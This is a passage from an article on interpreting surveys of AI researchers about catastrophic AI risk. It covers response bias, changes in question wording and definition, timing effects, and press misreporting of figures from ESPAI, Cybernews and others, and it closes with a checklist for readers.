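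Most other measures of concern fell slightly, though, when they should also have risen if worried people had become more willing to reply. In 2024, 83% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, down from 86%, and the share for manipulation of public opinion fell from 79% to 77%. Support for giving safety research more priority rose from 70% to 72%, a change within sampling error. The share who would be most optimistic if AI progressed "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, but the total preferring a slower pace stayed close to a third.

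These results are also evidence against a general rise in alarm. The most plausible reading is that researchers gave a modestly higher probability to the very worst outcomes, perhaps because they expected powerful AI sooner, but selective replies could still account for part of the 4 points. Either way, "the median rose from 5% to 10%" is true but gives a poor idea of how much opinion moved.

### When the wording changes

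The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues also asked about the long-run effects of advanced AI, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. ESPAI's five-way question had a median of 5% in both 2016 and 2022. Read as a single series, the three figures suggest that researchers became less worried and then more worried again.

But Zhang and colleagues asked about *human*-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can do every or almost every task people can do now. ESPAI's machines have to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A researcher could consistently think the weaker machines in Zhang and colleagues' survey are less dangerous. Both surveys invited much the same kind of author, so the wording is a more likely explanation than the sample, although opinion may really have dipped.

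The same survey asked whether society should give AI safety more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% said yes, compared with 47% in 2016. (Grace and colleagues later gave the 2016 figure as 49%.) The wording had changed here too, which could explain the whole increase. The 2019 question described safety as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, and few engineers would oppose those goals.

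ESPAI went back to its own wording in 2022, which helps to separate the two cases. The share of respondents wanting more priority for safety was almost the same as in 2019, so the increase since 2016 was probably real. The median for extremely bad outcomes returned to 5%, which suggests that the 2% came from the new question. A surveyor who rewords a question can measure the effect of the change by giving the old wording to a random half of the sample for one round.

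Sometimes a later report gives the wrong definition for a survey's results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives ESPAI's dates but defines HLMI as machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, in which the even-chance date fell around 2040–2050. Matching a typical worker in most professions is much easier than outperforming everyone at everything, as ESPAI's definition requires, so a reader who applies the easier definition to ESPAI's date of 2047 will think researchers expect slower progress than they do.

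When two surveys differ in several ways, nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the gap in their results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives five possible reasons for the gap between its Harvard audience and ESPAI's respondents, including the audience's self-selection and an extra word in the question ("unimpeded"). The organisers could still learn something about how people changed their minds by asking the same audience before and after the event.

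### Answers from December 2024

AI Impacts released a preprint of its 2023 survey results about ten weeks after the survey closed. It later defended releasing results before a journal had accepted them, telling critics that publication is slow and survey results are more interesting early. The 2024 survey results took 21 months to appear.

A delay of 21 months could matter a lot in this field, because the HLMI date had moved five years in the fourteen months before the survey. If it kept moving at that rate, researchers surveyed in September 2026 would give a date of about 2034 or 2035. This extrapolates from only two points, and the shift in opinion may have slowed or reversed since the survey.

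AI itself certainly changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison of how well AI models and human researchers make decisions in AI research. Anthropic's 2025 models did better than the humans half the time, and in April 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. The paper also cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both figures come from companies reporting on themselves, so they deserve some caution. Still, nobody who answered a survey in 2024 could have taken such developments into account.

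Even the day on which someone answers a survey can affect their answer. *AI 2025 Forecasts*, from AI Digest, describes another survey from late 2024, in which people forecast what AI would achieve during 2025. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a new model, o3, and reported that it scored 24% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That was higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. Forecasts made afterwards were much higher. ESPAI was also collecting answers in December 2024, so its analysts could check for a similar jump by sorting the answers by date.

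The delay makes it harder to dismiss the answers as repetition of the news. The results came out during a wave of warnings from people at AI companies, but Portfolio points out that the researchers answered before those warnings. A researcher who gave an extinction-level outcome a 10% chance in December 2024 was not reacting to anything that happened in 2026.

### "Half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction"

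This is a natural way to shorten the 2024 results, and most of it needs correcting.

"Half" accurately describes the 51% figure, but "most" would go too far because the sampling margin is 2.6 points. The figure combines answers to three differently worded questions. SMARTmania doesn't make this clear when it says 1,489 people answered a question about extinction or permanent, serious weakening of humanity.

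"AI researchers" means people who published at one of six venues in 2023 and replied to the survey. About a tenth of those invited replied. Staff at the leading companies are probably under-represented.

A report that 51% of respondents "see a 10% chance" should say they "see at least a 10% chance", because the 51% includes the 26% who gave 25% or more. Leaving out "at least" makes it sound as if half the field agreed on one number.

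"Extinction" should be "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

"See", in the present tense, should be "saw in December 2024".

A fair version is only a little longer: "In December 2024, 51% of 1,489 published AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power." Portfolio comes close in its article's summary line, where it says that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or loss of power at 10% or more.

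On matching figures, the share of participants who gave 10% or more rose from 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. The increase looks larger if "half" in 2024 is compared with "a third to a half", the range AI Impacts gave in its plain-language summary of the 2023 round. The lower end of that range came from the five-way question, which the 51% leaves out.

Press reports on the 2023 round contained other mistakes. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines that January were all variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median answer as a finding about the actual risk. It also described the 5% as the chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the question about losing control had a median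 of 10%. IFLScience called the 5% a mean, when the mean on the general question was 16.2%.

Leaving out disempowerment made the results sound more frightening than they were, while the errors about loss of control and the mean made the researchers seem less worried than they were. Readers therefore can't correct for bad reporting by assuming that the truth is milder than the headline.

### A survey of 103 researchers

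The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, so its answers are nearly two years newer than ESPAI's. Playtech's headline gives the main result, that almost 40% want companies to slow the development of advanced AI systems. The margin of sampling error on a 39% share is nearly 10 points either way, so the true figure could easily be 30% or 48%. To judge how well the 103 represent AI researchers, a reader would also need to know how Cybernews found them and how many people declined.

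The Cybernews survey and ESPAI both reported a figure near 10%, but the two figures measure different things. In the Cybernews survey, ten respondents (9.7%) chose the answer that AI's long-term effect on humanity would be extremely negative. In ESPAI, 10% is the probability that the median respondent gave to an extremely bad outcome. Someone who gave that probability would most likely tell Cybernews that she expects a good outcome, as 48.5% of its respondents did. The two surveys could therefore describe people with identical opinions.

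Cybernews also asked how plausible it was that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Of those who answered, 30.4% said "very plausible" and 33.3% "somewhat plausible". People differ over what counts as plausible, so a headline that combined these answers to say that nearly two thirds of researchers see a major risk could mislead. The percentages match 31 and 34 people out of 102, rather than 103, so one person seems to have skipped the question. One missing answer makes no practical difference here, but the same arithmetic can show when a percentage is based on a much smaller group than the headline suggests.

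A second report appears to give a stronger result. Sandle (2026) writes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Digital Journal) that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. His summary of the article doesn't name Cybernews.

The two reports probably describe the same survey. Sandle's article appeared on 7 November 2026, about a month after Cybernews finished, and both reports deal with self-improving systems. The percentages are also compatible. More than half of 103 is at least 52 people, and "almost 40%" is about 40, so the reports agree if roughly a dozen people wanted development to stop. But this isn't proof, and without confirmation either way, a careful writer shouldn't attribute Sandle's figure to Cybernews or cite the reports as two separate surveys that support each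 other.

The "more than half" figure is also not directly comparable with the 34% who preferred a slower pace in ESPAI's 2024 round. ESPAI asked which pace of global progress would make people most optimistic, and it didn't offer a halt as an option. Support for slowing down may well have grown since 2024, but these surveys can't show whether it did.

In small press surveys, a few striking answers can also dominate the coverage. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely a catastrophe was before 2050, using a definition much like ESPAI's. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the most pessimistic answers, 60% to 80%, came from three mathematics professors at a single university. If those three answers averaged 70%, they would add about 4 percentage points to the mean of all 50.

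### A checklist for readers

1. Who could have been invited, and what share of them replied?
2. How many people answered this particular question, as opposed to the whole survey?
3. What exactly did the question ask? Look for the outcome (extinction, disempowerment, a million deaths), the deadline and anything people had to assume.
4. Is the figure a median, a mean or a share of respondents? If it is a share, what did those people have to answer to be counted?
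5. When did people answer? In a comparison over time, check that the first four answers are the same for both dates.
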